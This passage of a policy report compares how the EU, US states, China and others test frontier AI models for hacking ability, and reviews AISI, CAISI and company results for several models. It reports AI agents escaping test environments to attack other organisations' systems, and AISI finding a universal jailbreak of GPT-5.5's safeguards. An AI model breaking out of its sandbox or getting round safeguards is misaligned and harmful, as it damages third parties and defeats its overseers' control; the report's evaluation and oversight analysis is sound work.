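Evaluators must also get enough computing power and staff, and, where appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives 20 business days, or about four weeks, as an example of enough time for most tests. Trump's executive order sets a similar figure, 30 days, but as a maximum rather than a guide to the minimum.

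### When a company must bring in outsiders

A company that follows the Code must have qualified independent evaluators, not just its own staff, test the model for each systemic risk, with two exceptions.

A company may skip outside testing if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code came out. The company must find that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, creates no materially different danger and has no known features that would make it riskier. A model that hacks better than any before it would fail the benchmark condition, so the exception mostly helps companies releasing models behind the frontier, which seems sensible.

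The other exception is for a company that looks for qualified evaluators but fails to appoint any. It has to start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and then count the missing tests as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. It can still release the model. This could become a loophole for hacking tests, because few outsiders can test a frontier model well. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the pool of qualified independent evaluators as thin.

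The company chooses its evaluators, and the Code does not require any of them to come from a government. The Code does bar the company from storing or analysing what evaluators type into the model, or the model's responses, without the evaluators' permission. Without this rule, a developer could collect an evaluator's secret tasks and train its next model on them.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta must still obey the Act, but it can choose another way to show that it does. Signing doesn't prove compliance, but Christoph notes that under the Commission's guidelines, companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information.

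### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, enforces these rules. It can ask a developer for its technical documents and test results under Article 91. If those aren't enough to judge whether the developer is complying, the office can test the model itself under Article 92. It can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the office. In either case it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

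The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, specifies what "access" can include. The Commission may ask for the source code, the model's parameters, the infrastructure that runs it, and every level of access the developer gives its own employees. It may also tell the developer to switch off any logging that would record the tests. On paper, these powers go well beyond anything in NIST's summary of the CAISI agreements.

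The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It has to consider whether an expert shares owners, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has had contracts with one during at least the previous 12 months. The regulation doesn't say that such a contract automatically disqualifies an expert, but past contracts could still rule out some of the best candidates, because private firms that test frontier models often work for the companies that build them.

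If the Commission finds a problem, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, it needs initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act and that serious damage could follow, so a high hacking score would not be enough by itself.

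ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent, Alphabet. He gives a lower limit of 1% for companies that refuse information or access, but Article 101 applies the 3% limit to refusals too.

Before the Commission can fine a company, it must share its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The company can ask to see the evidence and can challenge the decision in court. The European procedure is slower than the one in Trump's order, but the order gives developers no comparable rights.

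### Did the 2026 amendment weaken these powers?

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendment took effect on 27 July and gave companies more time to meet the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring. It did not delay the rules for frontier models. The Commission's consolidated text shows no changes to Article 92, and the powers took effect on 2 August as planned.

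According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the amendment did give the AI Office sole responsibility for AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model. ChatGPT, which OpenAI builds on its own models, is one example.

In July the office had 145 staff, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in its compliance team, according to Soares. The Commission had asked for 38 more staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. It has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser, whose job includes supporting model testing (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

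### The first requests

The AI Office has said it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if those fail, according to the law firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office made its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect.

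Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, confirmed the requests two days later in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* but did not name the companies. The Commission wanted to know how they protected their models from theft, how they monitored use after release, and how much access they gave to outside evaluators. The last question bears directly on whether the Code's rules on independent testing work in practice. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and ignoring that one can lead to a fine.

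The next requests followed incidents in the summer, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but it judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described by Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November the Commission asked further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

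By early December, the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

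The AI Office regularly uses the first of its powers. As of 6 December 2026, it had not announced any tests of a model under Article 92, any orders to a developer to change a model, or any fines under these rules. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell point out that the strictest duties therefore still depend on what companies say about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims, including their test results.

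A fine is probably a long way off. Christoph compares the Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened its first case under that law within months, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. The Commission also faces pressure from Washington. After it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". Unlike AISI, the Commission has a legal right to access, but it has not yet used that right against an American company.

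### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during a test?

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and both of the summer incidents happened during testing. Lawyers quoted in October doubted that the Commission could act on them at all. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the cases as a test of that limit.

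The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk properly during internal research. The Code partly supports this reading, because its signatories accept that they should assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. But the Code is voluntary, and companies could reasonably argue that it can't extend a law beyond the limits legislators set. The Act also excludes testing "in real world conditions" from its exemption, but that phrase was probably meant for planned trials, and nobody at OpenAI planned for its agents to attack Hugging Face.

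The most dangerous hacking tests take place inside the company, before release and without safeguards. If the exemption covers them, the EU can require a company to test its model before selling it but may have little say over whether the test itself is safe.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, was the first American state law aimed at frontier developers. The largest developers must publish and follow a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Unlike the EU's Code, the law does not require outside testing.

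The California law also defines the danger from hacking narrowly. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One qualifying cause is a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A model that helps a skilled gang carry out the same attack would not clearly fit that description, though the Code's definition of cyber offence plainly covers such help.

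Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not let state officials run the model themselves.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows much of the same design and takes effect in January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will assess large developers and publish yearly reports. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

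Illinois goes further on outside checks. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), the state's SB 315 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company complies with the law. An audit could reveal that a company skipped a test it had promised, but it doesn't by itself produce a second measurement of how well the model can hack.

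These laws are most useful when a company has made a specific promise, because a company with vague promises faces much less risk of a penalty. Under California's law, a large developer would now risk a penalty if it promised to share test results and then released a model without sharing them, as xAI did with Grok 4.

### Congress has not made testing compulsory

No federal law requires a developer to let the government test a model. An attempt to mandate federal reviews failed on 29 September 2026, the same day Trump met the heads of the AI companies at the White House. Soares reported in July that some lawmakers wanted developers to build in a "kill switch" that could suspend or shut down a model in an emergency. Such a switch would limit the damage from a dangerous model, but someone would still have to test the model to know when to use it.

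The politics may change in 2027, though Trump could still veto a bill. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' worries about AI and data centres, according to a *Financial Times* article that Uuk summarises. The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said the result offered a chance to discuss global rules with Congress but that this would take time.

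### Regulators that act after harm

Without a testing law, American regulators have turned to their general powers over any business. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios, the FTC later also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and told the company that people at other AI developers had received similar demands.

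The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company tells customers it tests its models carefully and the documents show otherwise, that may be deception. This gives the agency a way to get test records that CAISI can only request. But the FTC has no standard for how well a model should be tested, and a company that promised little and honestly disclosed a dangerous result might not have deceived anyone.

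On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the summer attack on Hugging Face. The state argues that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records and can make carelessness expensive, which gives other developers a reason to test more safely. But a lawsuit starts only after the damage is done, and a court may take years to decide, by which time the model will be obsolete.

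One advantage both cases have over the testing laws is that they don't depend on a definition of "frontier model" or "systemic risk", so a company can't avoid them by arguing that its model falls just below a threshold or was still in testing.

### China tests what models say

China has required some pre-release testing for longer than the EU has. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering a service that could shape public opinion. In practice, such services include most public chatbots. During an inspection, the company must explain its training data and algorithms and give regulators the technical help they need. Regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend a service.

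The assessment, however, is mainly about content. A 2024 technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, such as undermining state power, discrimination and copyright infringement. Reviewers sample the answers, and at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. Nobody has to test the model on a simulated network (a cyber range), so a model that can take over a company network could still pass. The Interim Measures also don't cover models that companies develop but don't offer to the public in China.

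Some state-backed Chinese institutes test AI models for hacking ability. Shanghai AI Laboratory reported in July 2025 that none of the Chinese or foreign models it had tested had reached even its early-warning level for cyber offence. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research bodies launched that February, presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes. It does research but has no power to hold back a model's release.

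The 2025 result is too old to apply to Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. China's rules did not prevent the release of either model. A regulator that mainly checks for forbidden content has little reason to block a model for being good at finding flaws in a browser.

### Countries that build few frontier models

Requiring testing or access is harder for governments in countries such as Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Canada, which use American and Chinese models but host few of the companies that build them.

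South Korea has the most demanding law of the five. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of the most powerful systems to assess and reduce risks and report the results to the science ministry, which can investigate suspected violations. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a negligible amount for a large American developer, and the government promised not to fine anyone for at least a year.

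In its AI law of May 2025, Japan asks companies to cooperate with government policy but sets no penalties. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada set up AI safety institutes in 2024, and Australia announced one in November 2025. These institutes mostly do research, develop test methods and advise their governments. Like AISI, they need a developer's consent to test an unreleased model, but they have less to offer in return than AISI does.

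They can pool their work through what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of institutes that first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Christoph lists the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea among its members and says it is developing shared approaches to evaluation and documentation. To compare and improve their methods, members tested AI agents for several dangers in a joint exercise published in July 2025. AISI led the part on hacking.

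Membership gives a country better tests, but not the models to run them on. A small institute can buy access to a released model like any other customer, with the safeguards on. It can also download an open-weight model and test it thoroughly. Its access to an unreleased American model depends on the developer, and perhaps on the US government. If the White House could put Britain's access in doubt with one request, a country with a smaller institute and less influence can't count on more reliable access.

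Open-weight models reduce this dependence. They trail the frontier by only a few months on hacking, so a country that tests each new one can learn fairly precisely what attackers will soon be able to download. But it won't learn much about the strongest closed models, whose test results would provide the early warning. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and the open letter to EU leaders asks them to support it. Such a board could help smaller countries if its members agreed to share results from unreleased models.

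### The rules compared

The table shows the main rules at the beginning of December 2026.

| Place | Developer's duty | Who tests | Government's access | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Assess and reduce systemic risks, which include cyber offence under the Code | Developer, usually with outside evaluators under the Code; the AI Office can also test | Documents, source code, model parameters and employee-level access | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
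| US federal government | No duty to submit a model | CAISI and the NSA, by agreement | Voluntary; the FTC can subpoena records | None for refusing a test |
| California | Publish a framework and risk summaries; report incidents | Developer | Reports only | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | Publish a framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Developer | Mainly reports | $3 million for repeat violations |
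| Britain | No duty to submit a model | AISI, by agreement | Voluntary | None for refusing a test |
| China | Security assessment and registration before many public launches | Developer and regulators, mainly for content | Explanations of data and algorithms, and technical help | Suspension of the service, among others |
| South Korea | Assess and reduce risks of the most powerful systems | Developer | Reports and investigations | 30 million won |
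| Japan | Cooperate with government policy | Developer; the national institute develops methods | Voluntary | None |

Illinois adds a yearly independent audit to duties of the Californian kind.

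## What happened when a company and a government tested the same model?

The most relevant hacking results AISI published in 2026 are for four American models: Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Where the developer's own results are also public, they broadly agree with AISI's on how well the model could hack. AISI added most by comparing models from different companies, which the companies could not easily do themselves, and by breaking through GPT-5.5's safeguards.

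### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and the most striking evidence of the model's hacking ability came from real software. Anthropic reported that the model could work out attacks on programs without their source code, and could turn known flaws that many users had not yet patched into working exploits. The company withheld the details of more than 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found because nobody had patched them yet. That was responsible, but it meant outsiders could not check most of the findings.

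The model's system card doesn't help much with this. Anthropic's safety policy had no threshold for hacking, so the card's summary of risks under that policy covers autonomous AI and chemical and biological weapons, but not hacking. The summary concludes that catastrophic risks remain low, although Anthropic was withholding the model because of its hacking ability. Anthropic also writes in the card that, late in testing, it found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities.

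AISI tested Mythos Preview before deployment, on its own tasks. The model solved 73% of the expert-level tasks on average, with five attempts at each and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. No model had completed a task at that level before April 2025. In "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a company network, Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of ten attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, the next best model.

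The model failed on "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. AISI warned against reading much into this, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and never reached the industrial equipment. The newer version that Anthropic supplied later completed "Cooling Tower", and it also completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts.

Anthropic and AISI both found a large improvement, but in different things. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the public evidence on Mythos, points out that Anthropic claimed a jump in finding and exploiting flaws in code. AISI's network attack test mixes those skills with others, such as reusing a stolen password. A model could improve a lot at taking over a badly run network without getting better at finding new flaws in a browser.

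CAISI's July report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 offers a closer check. In it, Mythos Preview scored well above GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, the set of known browser flaws. This supports Anthropic's claim about exploiting flaws but doesn't test its claim about finding them, because ExploitBench gives the model each flaw's location.

### GPT-5.5

GPT-5.5 offers the best comparison because OpenAI gave AISI and CAISI the same kind of access before launch. Each institute received a version representative of the one OpenAI planned to release and another that refused fewer hacking requests. OpenAI included both institutes' findings in its system card, alongside its own.

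OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High for hacking but not Critical. OpenAI's own tests included 15 small cyber ranges. The model got 16 attempts at each range and passed if at least one succeeded. GPT-5.5 passed 14 ranges. Two earlier models, GPT-5.3-Codex and then GPT-5.4, had passed 12 and 11.

OpenAI also tested GPT-5.5 on widely used, well-protected software, including browsers, to rule out the Critical level. The model worked for days and found promising memory errors, but it never produced a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI thought the model's main weakness was judging which leads to pursue further.

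According to the same card, AISI saw GPT-5.5 complete "The Last Ones" in only one of ten attempts, compared with a 93% pass rate on OpenAI's ranges. Much of the difference comes from the scoring. OpenAI counted a range as passed if the model completed it at least once in 16 attempts, whereas AISI measured how often the model succeeded. A model with a 10% chance of completing a range on each attempt would have an 81% chance of passing under OpenAI's rule (1 − 0.9¹⁶). AISI's attack was probably also longer than most of OpenAI's, which OpenAI describes as a few linked steps each.

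OpenAI's tests were harder than AISI's in one scenario, where the model had to get past software that watches for intruders and was temporarily locked out if it set off too many defences at once. GPT-5.5 passed, while both earlier models had failed. AISI's ranges had nothing like this, so its result applies only to poorly defended networks. OpenAI's result is limited evidence about defended networks because it comes from a single scenario. Irregular, which also tested GPT-5.5 for OpenAI, still saw weak operational security (staying unnoticed) as an obstacle to using the model in real attacks.

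CAISI's findings take up two short paragraphs in the card, with no scores. GPT-5.5 did better than earlier GPT models on capture-the-flag tasks and on a test of finding flaws, but when CAISI's specialists probed the model by hand, they saw only a "marginal increase" over GPT-5.3-Codex. They mostly used the launch version and switched to the other version when the model refused. Without CAISI's scores, readers can't tell whether this made the model look less capable than it did in AISI's tests or whether the specialists judged it more strictly than an automated scorer would.

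### Was GPT-5.5 better at hacking than Mythos Preview?

AISI published its own report on GPT-5.5 after the launch. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 solved an average of 71.4% of expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. That 2.8-point difference doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI had taken the lead.

But the figures and the order of the top two models changed between one account of AISI's tests and the next. In OpenAI's system card, GPT-5.5 averaged 66.7% on AISI's tests, with a margin of error of 15.9 percentage points, and came second, presumably to Mythos Preview, which was originally at 73%. AISI may have repeated some runs, corrected the scoring or changed the set of tasks.

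GPT-5.5 scored only slightly higher than Mythos Preview on AISI's expert tasks. AISI's scores and margins in the card are consistent with a set of 21 tasks, which at five attempts each makes 105 attempts. If so, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 75 attempts (71.4%) and Mythos Preview in 72 (68.6%), a difference of three. AISI described GPT-5.5's overall lead on these tasks as within the margin of error. Both models were further ahead of the next two, GPT-5.4 at 52.4% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 at 48.6%.

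The number of attempts an attacker gets matters more than the difference between the two models. In the card, GPT-5.5's score rose from 66.7% to 90.5%, with a margin of 12.9 points, when AISI counted a task as solved if any of the five attempts worked.

The range results are noisier still. AISI's figure for GPT-5.5 on "The Last Ones" was one success in ten attempts in the system card, two in its own report and three in a post in May. AISI attributed Mythos Preview's improvement to the newer version but did not explain the change for GPT-5.5. A model with a true success rate of 30% would get one success or none in about 15% of sets of ten attempts, so all three figures are compatible with the same ability. Even the difference between Mythos Preview's six successes and GPT-5.5's three could be luck.

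So I think the two models are about equal on AISI's tests, though Mythos Preview may be ahead on ranges. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag tasks but lost to it on browser flaws.

That rough tie was still the most useful result of the government tests in April. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could have run the other's model with its safeguards reduced. Without AISI, the public would have had only two sets of company results on different tasks, one from a company that was withholding its model and the other from a company that was selling its model. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI attributes the similarity to general progress in programming and working independently, which increasingly produces hacking ability as a by-product. If that is right, other developers should reach the same level without trying to.

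Irregular and AISI both found that GPT-5.5 is better than GPT-5.4. But Irregular helped build AISI's advanced tasks, so their agreement is somewhat weaker confirmation than two unconnected results would be.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

Only GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra completed AISI's hardest range. AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the public could use the first model for about three months before seeing the government's result. AISI may have had results earlier and kept them private.

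OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes only one outside test of the model's hacking ability, by Irregular. The card for GPT-5.5 described tests by AISI and CAISI as well as Irregular.

Unlike "The Last Ones", Zero Energy has no route that its builders planted for an intruder to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network whose design went through a security review. The aim was to see whether a model could find an unintended way in. In the fullest news account, *OpenAI五小时攻破最难“黑客考题”*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Chen (2026) reports that the network imitates a firm doing sensitive commercial research and that AISI spent five months designing and building it. The models got only a general instruction to break in.

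GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the attempts it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never succeeded. Twelve successes in a row are much firmer evidence than three in ten. A model that succeeded less than 78% of the time would have under a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

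The methods the models used to break in may matter more than how often they succeeded. AISI saw the models form ideas, run experiments and write their own tools, as a human researcher would. It called this "original and experimental security research" and had not seen it in earlier tests, according to CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

This bears on a question OpenAI's system card left open. In September OpenAI rated Astra Critical, while Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Zero Energy comes close to directly testing one part of OpenAI's definition of Critical, a new kind of attack on a well-protected target. A government body with nothing to sell got the result you would expect if OpenAI's rating were right.

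However, Chen reports that a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to the internal network than AISI had intended, although they still had no login details. The network was also smaller than a typical company's, and nobody was monitoring it. AISI concluded that the models can break into a hardened network, but not that they could stay hidden in a real one or do damage there. It also called the result a lower limit on what the models can do. Both can be true, because the test was too easy in some ways and AISI may not have drawn out the models' best performance.

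The testers agree that Astra is far ahead of Sol, but the size of the gap depends on the test. On reverse-engineering tasks that OpenAI ran with four attempts each, Astra solved 99.2% and Sol 68.7%. On Irregular's hard challenges in real software and hardware, Astra solved 39% and Sol 17%. On Zero Energy, Astra succeeded on every attempt and Sol on none.

A long attack can turn a moderate difference in skill into an extreme difference in results. If an attack has 20 steps that must all work, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish about 1% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 82%. Real models can go back and retry a step, so the arithmetic is only an illustration. It suggests that one model may never succeed on a range and the next may succeed almost every time, with little warning in between. OpenAI's and Irregular's shorter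 tasks are better for spotting a model that is getting close to that point.

The table brings together the main results for the four models.

| Model | Tester | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | AISI | Expert tasks, 5 attempts each, up to 50 million tokens | 73%, later given as 68.6% |
| Mythos Preview | AISI | "The Last Ones", 10 attempts, up to 100 million tokens | 3 successes, then 6 with a newer version |
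| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 15 small ranges, 16 attempts each | 14 completed at least once |
| GPT-5.5 | AISI | Expert tasks, up to 50 million tokens | 66.7%, later given as 71.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | AISI | "The Last Ones", 10 attempts, up to 100 million tokens | 1 success, later given as 2 and then 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | CAISI | Capture-the-flag tasks, finding flaws, probing by specialists | Better than earlier GPT models; no scores |
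| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Sandbox Bench, 22 tasks | 10 solved |
| GPT-6 Astra | Irregular | Long attack scenarios | 59% average success |
| GPT-6 Astra | AISI | Zero Energy, cyber safeguards off | 11 successes in 11 completed attempts |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | AISI | Zero Energy, cyber safeguards off | 12 successes in 12 attempts |

### Did a government finding delay or change a release?

The clearest change came after AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards. Its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single method that got forbidden hacking help for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acts by itself. OpenAI then updated its safeguards. Digital Watch reported that a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked. OpenAI's internal safety committee judged the safeguards sufficient, and the model went on general release.

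The government test probably improved the product, though nobody outside OpenAI confirmed by how much. But a finding like this does little to bind a company. If AISI had been able to withhold approval, OpenAI would have had to fix the configuration and wait for another test. Because the agreement was voluntary, OpenAI could launch without that second test.

AISI's findings about hacking ability are harder to connect to any release decision. OpenAI describes the AISI and CAISI capability tests in the GPT-5.5 card but mentions no resulting delay or condition. There was no obvious reason for either, because AISI's result agreed with OpenAI's rating. A model that sometimes takes over a weak, undefended network is still below a threshold that requires attacks on hardened targets. The delays that companies explained publicly, for Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, followed the companies' own tests.

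In the summer of 2026, the US government restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 through export controls, and OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The government did not publish test results that would let outsiders judge whether the models' hacking ability justified either decision. The December report that the NSA had held back several models did not name them, and the agency denied slowing AI.

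The Zero Energy result came out too late to affect either launch publicly, but it changed the advice to defenders. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said that the newest models could possibly, or even probably, break into some British companies' networks, given the standard of security the NCSC usually sees. The NCSC told organisations that any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date and that they should patch flaws within hours of finding them. It expects open-weight models, whose safeguards attackers could remove, to have similar abilities in 2027.

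No launch delays are known to have resulted from government tests, but we would expect to hear little about them even if they had happened. A company that postponed a launch after a bad government result would have good reasons to keep quiet or give a different explanation. AISI depends on the companies' goodwill, CAISI publishes almost nothing about American models, and the NSA's results are classified.

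The absence of public reports that a government finding delayed a frontier release is only weak evidence that none did. To use invented numbers, if you thought there was a 50% chance that at least one such delay had happened, and a 20% chance that the public would learn of it, hearing of none would lower your estimate only to about 44%. Similarly, if officials say their secret tests have stopped dangerous releases, nobody outside can check. A company could settle much of the question by listing in each system card what it changed after every outside test.

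## Which evaluators have the access, skill and facilities that a good test needs?

Developers have the best access to their own models and the most computing power for testing them. Among outsiders, AISI has the strongest public record of hard tests. CAISI gets similar versions of the models but has far less money. The NSA probably knows the most about real attacks, but its secrecy makes it hard to judge how well it tests AI. All three depend on the companies to tell them which models exist.

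### From the public product to the company's records

Access can mean anything from an ordinary customer account to the company's private files. The table shows what a tester can learn at each level and who had that access in early December 2026.

| Access | What a tester can learn | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | What an ordinary customer can get the model to do | Anyone |
| Version with reduced safeguards | What the model could do if its protections failed | The developer, AISI, and often CAISI |
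| Visible reasoning | Why the model succeeded or got stuck | The developer; anyone, for many open-weight models |
| Parameters | Whether further training brings out more ability | The developer; anyone, for open-weight models; the EU's AI Office can demand them |
| Internal systems and records | Whether stronger versions exist, and whether the company left out bad results | The developer; the AI Office can demand some of this |

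The NSA is missing from the table because nobody has published what access it gets. Officials reportedly promised high-security environments, which could mean that the NSA holds a copy of the parameters or only that it uses a locked-down connection to the company's servers.

Most outside researchers work at the first level. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most third-party assessments rely on public products and public information. This can skew hacking tests, because OpenAI makes Astra refuse a wider range of hacking requests from accounts that it considers higher risk. A researcher who sends hundreds of such requests may be testing a product that refuses more than it would for a criminal with a new account.

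A version with reduced safeguards, like those in AISI's Zero Energy tests, solves that problem, but the tester has to trust that the company has removed the refusals without weakening the model.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers usually hide the full text from customers. A tester who can read it may learn whether a model stopped because it lacked a skill, lost track of its plan or decided to refuse, and whether it recognised a published flaw instead of discovering one. The text is an incomplete record of how the model reached its answer, but it is much more useful than a score alone. OpenAI monitors Astra's full runs, including this reasoning. Public documents don't make clear how much of it government testers see.

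A tester who has a model's parameters no longer needs the company to prepare a special version. The tester can train the refusals away, train the model further on hacking tasks, and run the model on a closed network where the developer can't watch. CAISI could do all this with the Chinese model GLM-5.2, but it didn't have Z.ai's training records, so it couldn't check directly whether the training data included the answers to public tasks.

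Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to see how a company trains its models and allocates its computing power, to read its records of safety decisions, and to interview its staff. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system, though at the second level the auditor sees more private information and assesses the company as a whole. At the highest level, the auditor could rule out significant deception.

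They described the first level as the best current practice in January 2026, and the top two as not yet feasible. Even a good outside test therefore depended largely on the company's honesty. Developers usually granted private access through individual contracts with unpublished terms, and could influence the test's timing and scope and what the tester published.

### Budgets and staff

CAISI's $10 million a year is about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News. That ratio fits the £66 million reported for AISI. The gap is about to widen. On 24 October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for AISI, or $161 million according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Even spread over four years, the extra money would come to about $40 million a year, four times CAISI's current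 budget.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than a hundred technical experts, according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech the minister gave in October (Narayan, 2026). But AISI also studies other subjects, such as how well AI models can persuade people, so its hacking team has only part of the staff and money.

The NSA is far larger, with tens of thousands of military personnel, civilians and contractors at its headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland, according to VandeHei. He called it the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test top models by attacking them. That probably goes too far, since CAISI's findings on GLM-5.2 roughly matched AISI's. But CAISI can't match the NSA's experience of breaking into real networks with people defending them.

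The size of the NSA is also a poor guide to how many of its people test AI models, since most have other jobs. Trump's order gave agencies no new money for testing. Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) reported in June that cuts by DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting programme, had "gutted" US security teams. Critics told the outlet that the order might offer only the appearance of monitoring.

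Britain uses secret knowledge in its tests without handing all of the testing to a spy agency. AISI built its harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ. The NCSC can advise on what a realistic network looks like, while AISI runs the tests and publishes the results. CAISI's work with other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce could serve the same purpose, but CAISI has published no comparable range.

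The companies' biggest advantage is computing power. In October OpenAI and Anthropic offered up to £200 million in credits for using their models to a new British biosecurity laboratory, which is separate from AISI, Britain's main AI testing body. The credits will pay for research on biological threats, not for testing models, and they cost the companies less than their face value. But at list prices, the full amount is about three times AISI's reported yearly budget.

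### Hiring people who could earn more elsewhere

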